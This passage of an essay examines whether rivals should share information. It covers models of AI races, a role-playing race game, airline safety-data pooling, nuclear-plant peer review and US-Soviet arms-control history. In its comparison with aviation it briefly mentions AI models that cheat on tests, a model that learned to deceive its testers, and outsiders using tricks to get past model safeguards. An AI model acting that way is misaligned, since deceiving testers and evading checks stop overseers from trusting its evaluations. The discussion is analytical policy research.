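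If neither team knows anything, each has an even chance of winning. If North cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 55%, but a tenth of its wins now end in disaster, so its chance of a successful win falls to about 49%. Both teams therefore maintain complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

If each team knows its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that number. A team with a capability of 0.4 can win only against an even weaker rival, so it takes a risk and chooses a safety level of 0.2. A team near the top of the range can be more careful and still have a good chance of winning.

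If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The follower drops all its precautions because it would rather risk a disaster than lose, so the leader can keep only as many precautions as its lead allows.

| North's capability | South's capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.8 | 0.4 | 10% | 0% |
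| 0.9 | 0.1 | 55% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 80% | 90% |

When both teams know each other's capability, close races become much more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. Averaged over all possible pairs, the risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows the other's.

The formulas give the following risks for other numbers of teams and levels of enmity.

| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | No knowledge | Own capability | Everyone's capability |
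|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. With *µ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%.

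The last row of the table contradicts the paper's abstract, which states that the danger increases the more teams know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues qualify this claim later in the paper, noting that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when *µ* and enmity are both low. They would encourage teams to share what they know in those situations and keep it secret in others, though they add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

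The finding that complete ignorance is safest has little practical use. Armstrong and colleagues thought such ignorance roughly described AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A company that tests its own models every week can't return to that state. It can only choose between the last two columns, where the differences are smaller and vary in direction.

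### When the better team can lose

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states instead of several teams and let luck play a part. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

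where e is the mathematical constant and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 88% if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Complete ignorance is still never riskier than private knowledge, but whether public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge now depends on *m*. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with *µ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is riskier when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. As *m* approaches zero, cutting corners gains nothing and the risk disappears under both public and private knowledge.

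This happens because the danger has a different source in each condition. With public knowledge, the danger comes from close races, where a small cut in safety can decide the winner. Once luck matters more, the same cut improves a state's chance of winning by less, so both states soon become more careful. With private knowledge, the danger comes from states that believe they are behind, and they have less reason to change their behaviour as *m* falls.

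High decisiveness isn't enough by itself, either. When the better performer always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give nearly equal risks (about 49%) for the plotted values. With enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is riskier in that case only if *µ* is above about 1.44. So the argument against letting rivals know each other's position holds only if the race is decisive, enmity is strong and capabilities vary a good deal.

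Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with two Cold War examples. In 1957 Soviet leaders boasted about how many long-range missiles they were producing, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States quickly built up its own arsenal, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. It might not have raced if it had known the true numbers. In the second example, accurate information led the United States to speed up. The launch of Sputnik publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and President Eisenhower responded by accelerating a delayed satellite project.

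These cases make the argument easier to follow but don't test it. There is only one case for each combination of large or small gap and public or private knowledge. "Risk" also means cutting corners on safety in the model, but in the missile case it mostly means building more weapons.

The paper's advice also depends on the stage of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend openness about capabilities early on, when progress is uncertain, and find privacy safer near the end. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Anyone who thinks it is close would instead conclude from the same model that privacy is safer.

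They also mention a possibility that the model leaves out by treating *m* as common knowledge. A state might cut corners merely because it believes its rival thinks the race is decisive, even if it does not think so itself. North and South could therefore race even if both privately doubt that a small lead matters. Showing each other their test scores would not correct this, because each would need to learn what the other believes about the race.

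### When rivals can respond to each other

In both models each side chooses its safety level once, so it can use knowledge of a rival's position only to decide how much risk to take. Two models from 2026 let companies watch and respond to each other, and there knowledge of position mostly reduces the danger.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. While either is still developing, a disaster could end both companies' profits. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where the extra profit from moving ahead of a stopped rival no longer makes up for the added risk. Either company can safely stop there because it knows that the other will see this and then want to stop too.

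If South takes time to notice that North has stopped, North loses ground while it waits, and the risk continues. When detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops. In one of the paper's examples, though, racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average, and endless racing is an equilibrium only if a stop takes more than 15 units on average to detect. Lasting safe profits are worth so much more than a short race that even a small chance of South noticing in time makes it worth stopping. Faster detection still shortens the race, since each company would rather be the second to stop.

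Transparency can backfire when the companies deeply distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival would never stop. If news of what the other is doing travels slowly, two companies may be willing to stop together on an agreed date. If it travels faster, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and the agreement falls apart. If it travels faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile because the other will soon follow. In the paper's example, the agreement falls apart at the middle speed only if each company puts the chance that its rival would ever stop at roughly 7 to 12%. At higher levels of trust, increasing transparency never rules out stopping.

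In the other model, which Fudenberg and Koh published two months later in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), companies can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading company's technology is ahead of it. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research does. The possible outcomes depend on the hazard, which is the rate at which disasters occur while technology is ahead of safety. When the hazard is low, the companies race, and when it is high, each has reason to hold back even if the other doesn't. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

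In that middle range, both companies would prefer to pace, but neither gains by slowing down alone. In one illustration, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing. The outcome then depends on what each company expects the other to do, so an accurate understanding of a rival could change the outcome even if neither company's interests changed.

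Pacing is harder when companies can see each other's released models but not those still in development. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before anyone notices, and it keeps this lead even if its rival then races too. Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay between development and release is short enough. The table applies their condition to the profit, discount and safety values from one of their illustrations, but with a constant hazard. Time is in the model's own units.

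| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

An evaluator who works inside each company and reports on unreleased models would shorten the delay, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. The reports would also tell companies their positions in the race, which raised the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The newer models differ because in them a company expects its rival to detect and respond to any acceleration, so it has less reason to accelerate. If decisions about safety are hard to reverse, or if the race will be over before anyone can respond, the older model is the better guide. Otherwise I find the newer ones more convincing, although they include only two companies, and a third company that nobody monitors could undo the arrangement.

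### Knowing the danger and knowing how to reduce it

The case against sharing applies only to information about who is ahead. It does not extend to telling a rival how dangerous the technology is or how to make it safer, because in these models, companies cannot learn such things from each other. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows exactly how much risk each safety level carries, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies know the hazard.

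Their results still suggest what would follow if companies were wrong about the hazard. With the values in the last table, a company that believes the hazard is 0.3 will race whatever its rival does, while one that believes it is 1.2 has reason to hold back. If the true figure is 1.2 and South believes 0.3, South has to learn about the hazard before any information about North's position can help. Learning the truth might also lead two companies to start racing if they had been pacing because they overestimated the danger, though the race would be less dangerous than they had feared.

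Companies that agree about the danger may still race if each expects the other to go ahead regardless. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take at least as much care, and often more, when a disaster would harm them more. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the players go ahead however large the catastrophe would be. For example, if a developer, North, is certain that its rival, South, will release a dangerous model anyway, and the resulting disaster would hit both equally, then the size of the disaster has no bearing on whether North should release its own model first. The size does matter if North's restraint would make South more likely to hold back.

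The argument for sharing safety methods is stronger, and the model of Armstrong and colleagues supports it. Suppose a new method halves the speed that teams lose for any given level of safety. A team's score is then *c* − *s*/2, which ranks the teams as 2*c* − *s* would, so the method has the same effect as doubling *µ*. For two teams with full enmity and *µ* = 2, the method lowers the risk from 33% to 8% if each team knows only its own capability, and from 42% to 23% if each knows both teams' capabilities. Even if sharing the method also revealed the teams' capabilities, the risk would fall from 33% to 23%.

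This calculation assumes that the method doesn't also help the teams build more capable models, though it might. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives similar support, since faster progress in safety research widens the range of hazards at which pacing is an equilibrium. With a constant hazard and the same profit values, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.5 if safety research advances at half the companies' top speed, and at 0.1 if it advances at nine-tenths of that speed. But the companies in that model don't do the safety research themselves, so it can't show whether they would share it.

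A leader may also share other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. Stafford and Trager analyse such a pact in *The IAEA Solution*. It can sometimes enforce itself, because a side that breaks the terms loses what it gains from the other. It also gives the laggard a reason to admit that it is behind, which a company in a race otherwise rarely has.

### People playing the race

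Intelligence Rising is a game in which people act out such a race. A group of academics has been developing it since 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes players sitting around a table with cards and dice, usually in four teams. Some teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and others play the executives of companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, or about three in a shortened version. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators, told Axios that players of the online version tend to lose interest or start answering email.

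Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. They report that the companies generally end up racing and emphasise safety to governments while "often deprioritizing it internally". Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. Gruetzemacher says that the course of a game also depends heavily on who holds power in the United States, and that safety can remain a priority if players treat it as part of national security.

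The use of force is a problem for the more reassuring half of the mathematical results. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge makes a lopsided race safer because the leader can relax and the laggard gains little by cutting corners. In the game, a laggard can also attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real states may do this, but leave it out of their model. If governments behave as the players did, proof that one side is far ahead could be as dangerous as proof that the two are level.

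Facilitators who have watched dozens of games can tell a recurring pattern from the quirks of one group, and they may notice moves that no modeller thought of. But they can't easily tell how much of the pattern comes from the game itself. Its designers decided what the teams could do and what counted as success, and some of them also reported what usually happened. Players also face no real consequences, which may make them quicker to start a war. To find out whether knowing a rival's position causes more racing, researchers would need to run the same scenario with capabilities hidden in some games and public in others.

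The facilitators' reports also don't show whether players came to understand each other. The reports rely on what the facilitators observed, and Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) say in their preprint that an evaluation of the participants is still to come. Measuring this understanding would not be hard. Players could give paired judgments before and after the game, once for themselves and once as they think a rival would answer. The researchers would also need a comparison with people from other tables, of the kind the cartoon experiment lacked, because all players may just absorb the designers' idea of how an AI race works.

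## Competing airlines that pool safety data

US airlines compete for passengers, but since 2007 they have pooled records of their own errors and near misses through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). This is the best-documented case of commercial rivals learning about a danger together. ASIAS analyses the records, and a separate body, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), decides what to do about the hazards identified.

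CAST came first, and ASIAS's *About* traces it to two crashes in 1996 that killed 340 people. A White House commission told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years, and the FAA and the industry set up CAST in 1997. CAST's overview lists the rival manufacturers Boeing and Airbus among its members, along with airline associations and pilots' unions. In its early years CAST worked mainly from past accidents. ASIAS added data from ordinary flights so that members could find hazards before they killed anyone.

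### What goes in and what comes back

Airlines submit flight-recorder data and written reports in which pilots and other staff can admit a violation without fear of punishment. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the US transport department's Office of Inspector General, reports that each airline removes anything that identifies the crew or the company before sending the data to MITRE, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA. Each member has signed an agreement with MITRE on storing, using and passing on the data.

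MITRE removes whatever could still identify a flight, such as the aircraft's tail number, and combines the records with radar tracks, air traffic controllers' reports and weather data. A recorder may show that an aircraft came in too fast, and the pilot's report may explain why. The FAA (2020) told Congress that airlines were unwilling to share sensitive data until these protections existed. Even then, airlines did not agree until 2015 to let analysts merge the records for individual flights.

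Each airline still owns the data it submits, and ASIAS promises that no other member can view it directly. Under the arrangement described in the 2013 audit, a board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions had to approve every analysis. The FAA had only about 70 accounts with access to confidential material.

An airline mainly gets back a benchmark that compares its own record with the average for similar airlines. In an invented example, an airline might learn that 12 in 1,000 of its landings at a certain airport are unstable, compared with an average of four. It would know that it had a problem, but not which competitor was doing best. Twice a year, more than 500 airline safety staff also meet privately in person to discuss hazards.

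So the airlines come to share knowledge about the task while learning little about each other's plans or motives.

Pooling also reveals dangers that members may not recognize from their own data. Suppose a dangerous malfunction happens once in 200,000 flights. An airline that makes 100,000 flights a year will see it about once every two years and may dismiss it as a fluke, but 40 such airlines together will see it about 20 times a year. NBAA's *Safety Data Sharing*, written for business aviation, gives this as a reason to join, since many operators have too little data to understand their own risks. In the road accident experiment, by contrast, each investigator already had an important clue and only needed to mention it.

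### Too many terrain alarms

One of the first hazards to go through the whole process involved the system that warns airliner crews when they are getting too close to the ground. Crews had been reporting incorrect or needless warnings, and a crew that hears many false alarms may be slow to react to a real one.

ASIAS analysts studied alarms in Northern California, and the FAA later used the findings to identify other places with the same problem. CAST's *Minimum Vectoring Altitude (MVA) Reevaluation* (2018) describes a follow-up study that drew on several databases covering 1981 to 2008. The study found that newer software would prevent most of the unwanted alarms. But some aircraft couldn't run the new software, so CAST also wanted the FAA to add a margin to its minimum vectoring altitudes, the lowest heights to which controllers may direct an aircraft in a given area.

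CAST adopted this measure on 6 August 2009. It gave the FAA a year to review the altitudes at the worst sites and another year to change them where necessary. CAST estimated that the work would take the equivalent of two full-time government staff. Its document records every step as complete but doesn't give the number of alarms before and after, so it shows that the members acted on the finding but not whether the action worked.

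This was an easy case for rivals because changing the altitudes cost the airlines nothing directly and gave none of them an advantage. Other cases have taken far longer. At Denver, aircraft approaching two parallel runways kept setting off each other's collision alarms. The FAA and the industry didn't adopt an angled approach to one of the runways until 2022, after what ASIAS calls a decade-long effort.

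### How much safer flying became

By September 2020 ASIAS had data from 41 airlines, which the FAA said accounted for 99% of air carrier operations (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2021). At least in the early years, the airlines shared less data than their membership suggests. In 2013 the members made 95% of the flights by large US airlines, but ASIAS had recorder data for only about 41%. Some aircraft were too old to supply any. One airline captured only 60 to 75% of its data because it lacked mechanics to download it. MITRE could ask for better data but could not require it.

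The best-known claim for the programme is an 83% fall in risk. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* gives this as the fall in the fatality risk of US commercial aviation from 1998 to 2008, and credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". ASIAS gives the same percentage for the fall in the rate of fatal accidents, and says that CAST reported it in autumn 2007. The two measures differ because fatality risk also depends on how many people die in each accident.

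The dates matter more than the difference in measures. ASIAS began in autumn 2007, when the fall was nearly complete, so pooling confidential data can't have caused it. CAST could have contributed, because it had been choosing safety measures for ten years by then, but there was no American industry without CAST to compare the result with. Fatal crashes are also so rare that one or two can greatly change a year's figures, and CAST set its target soon after a very bad year.

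In *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, McCollum gives ASIAS much of the credit for the country's safety record, but the article comes from MITRE, which runs the programme. A more modest way to gauge its contribution is to count the safety measures it has led to. Of the 76 that CAST identified between 2007 and the 2013 audit, five came from confidential ASIAS data. ASIAS now reports 24, from more than 150 studies. The first that did not follow an accident or incident came in 2014.

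We can still learn about rivals from the early fall. If CAST deserves part of the credit, competitors contributed to it mostly by studying accidents that anyone could read about and agreeing on what to do. They didn't need each other's secrets to decide which of many known dangers to tackle first.

### What takes the place of a common goal

Airlines compete for the same passengers, and none can give orders to the others. Several features of the industry make up for this.

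Passengers tend to judge flying as a whole, so a crash can hurt airlines that had nothing to do with it. The government responded to the crashes of 1996 by setting a target for the entire industry, not just for the two airlines involved. An airline therefore usually has its own reason to warn a competitor about a danger.

US airlines also have a long custom of not advertising themselves as safer than their competitors. ASIAS supports this custom with a rule that members may use its information only to address hazards to the whole system. An airline therefore has little to gain from keeping a safety finding to itself, and less to fear from admitting a mistake. The drawback is that passengers can't easily choose the safer airline. The custom also prevents the unravelling that economists would expect, because nobody can infer anything from one airline's silence about safety when every airline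 is silent.

The people who write the reports need protection too. AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* mentions that American and Delta once withdrew from the pilots' reporting programme over concerns that pilots were being punished for what they had disclosed. Two of the country's largest airlines therefore gave up a source of safety information because of these concerns.

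MITRE doesn't sell tickets or aircraft, so it gains nothing by leaking one airline's data to another. It works for the FAA, so it isn't completely neutral, but the airlines' main worry about the FAA is that it will use their data to punish them, which the programme's rules forbid.

The FAA is a member and can carry out some of the agreed measures itself, as it did with the altitudes. In return, it has accepted limits on what its own staff may see, and most of the inspectors who oversee airlines cannot see the confidential data. In the 2013 audit, 74% of the inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS said that national trends from these data would improve their oversight. The FAA had promised to pass on such trends by 2010, but in 2021 the auditors found that it still hadn't. Some secrecy is probably necessary to keep the airlines sharing. But the auditors had asked for averages with all names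 removed, which would not expose any airline, so the restriction seems stricter than necessary.

### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

US nuclear power companies went further. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that March. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to watch each plant's operators at work and grade the plant. It gives the grades to the companies' chief executives but does not publish them, and they affect the price of the plant's insurance.

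Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because the operators believed that one more serious accident anywhere could finish them all. That fear resembles the airlines' concern about passengers, but it was stronger. The operators also had less to lose by helping. Most were regional monopolies when INPO began, so a visiting engineer could carry home a better way of running a reactor without taking a single customer from the plant that had devised it. (Some have competed since electricity markets opened in the 1990s, and the reviews have continued.)

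These visits give operators something close to cross-understanding, since engineers see how people at another company think and work. ASIAS is designed to keep airlines from seeing this about each other. A visit from a competitor's engineers would reveal far more commercially valuable information at an AI company than it did at the early members of INPO, so the airlines' arrangement is the more realistic model for AI companies.

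Peer pressure also had limits, even among companies that weren't competing. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before 1987, when the government regulator shut it down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

### Warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter and a regional jet flown by PSA Airlines for American Airlines collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the National Transportation Safety Board mainly blames the FAA, for putting a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failing to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The Board lists "the absence of effective data sharing and analysis" among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing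 factor.

Warnings had been accumulating for years in several systems. The counts below come from Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, and from slides by the board's data specialist, Price (2026), *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

| Source | Evidence near the airport | Use before the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes, February 2020 to October 2024 | In ASIAS, but did not lead to action on the route |
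| Collision alarms picked up by ground receivers | About 15 a month | Available to ASIAS, which did not actively monitor them |
| Automated FAA risk detection | 390 encounters a month within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet of height | Available to ASIAS, which did not actively monitor them |
| FAA radar analysis | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet on two helicopter routes | The FAA did not use it to track such encounters |

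Part of the problem was that ASIAS included nearly all airlines but not the Army, which operated the other aircraft. The Army also did not collect flight data from its own helicopters, so it didn't know how often they flew above the permitted height. PSA was a member of ASIAS but could not see the radar counts or the automated detections.

Helicopter operators were also largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. A programme that removes identities from its data may be good at finding trends, but it is poorly suited to alerting individual operators. The safety board now wants the FAA to tell the parties promptly after such an event, which would mean keeping track of who they were.

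Better sharing might not have been enough. Controllers at the airport had proposed moving or removing the helicopter route after a near collision in 2013, and members of their group recalled that their superiors did not explain why they rejected the idea. The FAA also refused to mark dangerous spots on the helicopter chart, saying that "hotspots" was a term for movement on the ground. Its automated system produced 874 reports of possible risks around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but its reviewers did not class any of them as a near midair collision. The controllers understood the danger correctly but had no authority to change the route.

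The organisations also lacked a common measure. Price notes that ASIAS's first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones, and that there was no standard definition of how close was too close. The problem extended beyond this airport. AIN's *FAA Progressing on Runway Safety Recommendations* (2025) reports that auditors found the FAA had no integrated way of analysing data on runway incursions (aircraft, vehicles or people on a runway where they should not be).

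### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI executives have cited aviation as a precedent for their own industry. The idea of a neutral custodian does seem to apply to AI, but much of what made the custodian useful to airlines does not.

Minor mishaps are frequent in aviation, and people understand how they lead to major ones. By January 2013, ASIAS could draw on more than 136,000 staff reports and recorder data from over 9 million flights. Analysts know why a false terrain alarm matters because they know how aircraft hit mountains. AI developers also have plenty of minor failures, such as models that ignore an instruction or cheat on a test. But the disaster they most fear has never happened, so they can't be sure which of these failures are early signs of it.

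An airline that reports a hazard, such as its crews approaching Denver too fast, also gives competitors little commercial advantage. But an AI company that explains why a model learned to deceive its testers may have to describe how it trained the model, which could be the most valuable thing it knows. Some AI hazards are more like the airlines'. For example, a report that outsiders are using a certain trick to get past a model's safeguards reveals little about how the company built the model.

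Aviation technology changes slowly enough for old data to stay useful. The terrain study used records going back 27 years, and two years passed between the adoption of the new measure and its deadline. AI companies replace their leading models within months. A benchmark that took a year to agree on might describe models that nobody uses any more, and a ten-year effort like the one at Denver would take too long to help.

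Anonymity would be harder to provide too. A report from one of 41 airlines could have come from any of them, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. If three developers pooled a number and got back the average, any two that shared their numbers with each other could calculate the third's. With only two developers, each could calculate the other's from the average and its own number. Written reports would be even easier to trace, since engineers who follow the field could often guess whose model a report described.

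Frontier developers, who have their own information exchange, could avoid part of this problem by letting a custodian see everything and pass on only a warning and a suggested test, with no averages or descriptions. The recipients would then have to trust the custodian that the danger was real, which airlines seldom have to do because they can look for the same problem in their own flight data. An AI company could run the suggested test on its own model, but if the test found nothing, that might mean either that the model was safe or that the test did not work on it.

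## American, Soviet and Chinese officials and scientists

Competing airlines answer to one regulator and trust one custodian with their data, but rival governments have no higher authority to fill either role. The United States and the Soviet Union still came to share some ideas about nuclear danger while each prepared for war with the other, and people who want the United States and China to cooperate on AI often cite this as a precedent. The precedent is mixed, because the Americans and Soviets sometimes shared facts or a way of measuring something and sometimes only vocabulary, and they were slowest to learn what to expect of each other.

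### How missile defence came to look dangerous

Around 1960 a group of American scientists and strategists, many of them at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, argued that a defence against missiles makes war more likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The victim could still fire back 100, enough to ruin the attacker, so neither side has a reason to attack. Now suppose each side also has a defence that can stop 100 missiles. The defence is nearly useless against a full attack, but it can stop everything the victim has left after a surprise attack. In a crisis, each side would be safer if it struck first, and each would know that the other could work this out too.

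Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits this group with a key role in creating the shared understanding behind nuclear arms control. Adler calls the group an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and want policy to follow from them. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders couldn't learn from experience how one might start, and they based their expectations partly on the experts' theories and models. Leaders who worry about an AI disaster are in a similar position today.

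Members of the group advised the Kennedy administration or took jobs in it, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, came to accept their case. The group also presented it to Soviet scientists, partly through Pugwash, a series of conferences on nuclear dangers that began in 1957. At the 1964 conference in India, the American physicist Murray Gell-Mann and the engineer Jack Ruina presented a paper against missile defences, which the Soviet participants mostly resisted. Three years later McNamara made the argument to the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey. Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and attack was immoral.

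Yet in May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each country two defended sites, later cut to one, with 100 interceptors per site, which was far too few to stop a large attack. Each side also promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance, and they set up a standing commission to deal with questions and complaints.

Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Their system around Moscow was weak, and the Americans had started building one that might have overtaken it. But there is some evidence that scientists' opinions reached the leadership. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, describe testimony that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, came to rely on Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences. Keldysh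 opposed heavy spending on missile defences and supported arms control. It is hard to say whether he learned this from Americans or worked it out independently, and we can't tell from one treaty how much the ideas mattered beyond the interests involved.

### What Soviet planners went on believing

The treaty did not in itself show that Soviet planners now thought about nuclear war as Americans did. BDM, a Pentagon contractor, was able to check this when it interviewed senior Soviet officers and defence officials in the last days of the Soviet Union. John Hines, who directed the study, compared their testimony with declassified American intelligence estimates in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995).

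The two sides did agree that a nuclear war would be disastrous. A Soviet defence ministry study in 1968 found that Moscow could not win one even by striking first. In 1972 Brezhnev and other leaders attended an exercise in which a simulated American attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85% of the country's industry. A general who was present recalled that Brezhnev trembled when he had to press a button as part of the exercise, and asked whether it was definitely only an exercise.

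On much else, as Burr and Savranskaya's account of the interviews makes clear, the two sides thought differently.

| Question | American planners | Soviet planners |
|---|---|---|
| Can a nuclear war stay limited? | Prepared limited strikes, hoping to control escalation | Doubted that it could stay limited for long |
| Are heavy land-based missiles destabilising? | Yes | Understood the argument but kept building them |
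| How aggressive is the other side? | Tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness | Believed the United States was preparing a first strike |
| Should we strike first if an attack seems imminent? | Kept the option in their war plans | Kept the option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980 |

Americans objected to heavy missiles because one carrying ten warheads could threaten five enemy missiles, at two warheads each, and was itself a tempting target. Soviet planners knew this reasoning, which is cross-understanding in one direction, but built the missiles anyway because these were cheaper than the alternatives and because Soviet geography made it hard to deploy submarines. American analysts overlooked how much power the Soviet defence industry had. According to the BDM study, factories delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for, and analysts in Washington took the extra missiles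 as a sign of aggressive plans.

American and Soviet officials drew opposite conclusions even from a fact both could see. Soviet satellite photographs showed that American missile silos were close together and had little overhead protection. The Soviet high command reasoned that nobody would leave missiles so exposed unless they meant to fire them first.

American and Soviet ideas were most alike on pre-emption, where the similarity was most dangerous. Each side believed that the other might attack and therefore wanted to be able to strike before the attack arrived. A researcher who surveyed planners in Moscow and Washington about pre-emption might have found strong agreement and mistaken it for a good sign.

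The interviews rely on fallible memories, and retired officers had a reason to present their old plans as defensive. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, wasn't entirely convinced by its conclusions about the defence industry. But some of the testimony is awkward for the people who gave it. According to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the general staff, said that meeting American generals in the late 1980s, about fifteen years after the ABM Treaty, had shown him how long both sides had misread each other.

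### Two explosions

In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. They did this because of an argument about the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

The negotiators of 1974 had left the checking to seismology. An underground explosion shakes the ground, instruments thousands of kilometres away record the tremor, and seismologists convert its magnitude into an estimate of the explosion's power. A typical formula is

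magnitude = *a* + 0.75 log₁₀(power in kilotons),

where *a* depends on the rock. The rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the tremor than the rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, so *a* is larger at the Soviet site. Suppose it is larger by 0.35, roughly what many seismologists estimated. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would then overestimate its power by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, and a legal explosion of 150 kilotons would look like an illegal one of 440. Both governments could have the same tremor on paper and still disagree about whether anybody had broken the treaty.

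Many seismologists thought they could fix this by calibrating the formula for the Soviet site. The Reagan administration thought seismology was not accurate enough, as the *Science* article *Test ban compliance* reports, and favoured a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electronics at the surface measure the remaining length many thousands of times a second. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* explains that this works because the shock wave from a more powerful explosion starts out faster. It also notes that such methods are more intrusive than seismic ones, since foreigners have to work beside the bomb.

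Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed at their Washington summit in December 1987 to try the methods out together. Reagan said on the day of the Nevada test (Reagan Library, 1988) that this Joint Verification Experiment was meant to make it easier to agree on ways of verifying the 1974 treaty. Scientists from both countries attended both explosions. Each side also gave the other data on five earlier tests, which helped to calibrate the seismic formula.

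The American and Soviet governments disagreed about what nuclear testing was for. Gorbachev wanted to end all testing. He had stopped Soviet tests for about a year and a half from August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration wanted to continue, arguing that a country that relies on nuclear weapons has to test them.

The choice of method was part of this disagreement. CORRTEX works only when the host announces an explosion in advance and lets visitors drill a hole beside it. It can therefore help verify a limit on large tests, but it cannot catch a small secret test under a total ban, for which seismology is the obvious tool. After the Soviet explosion, Reagan announced in another statement held by the Reagan Library that the experiments had demonstrated the effectiveness of "CORRTEX, our preferred method" and should lead the Soviet Union to accept its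 routine use. Soviet officials could take the same results as support for seismology.

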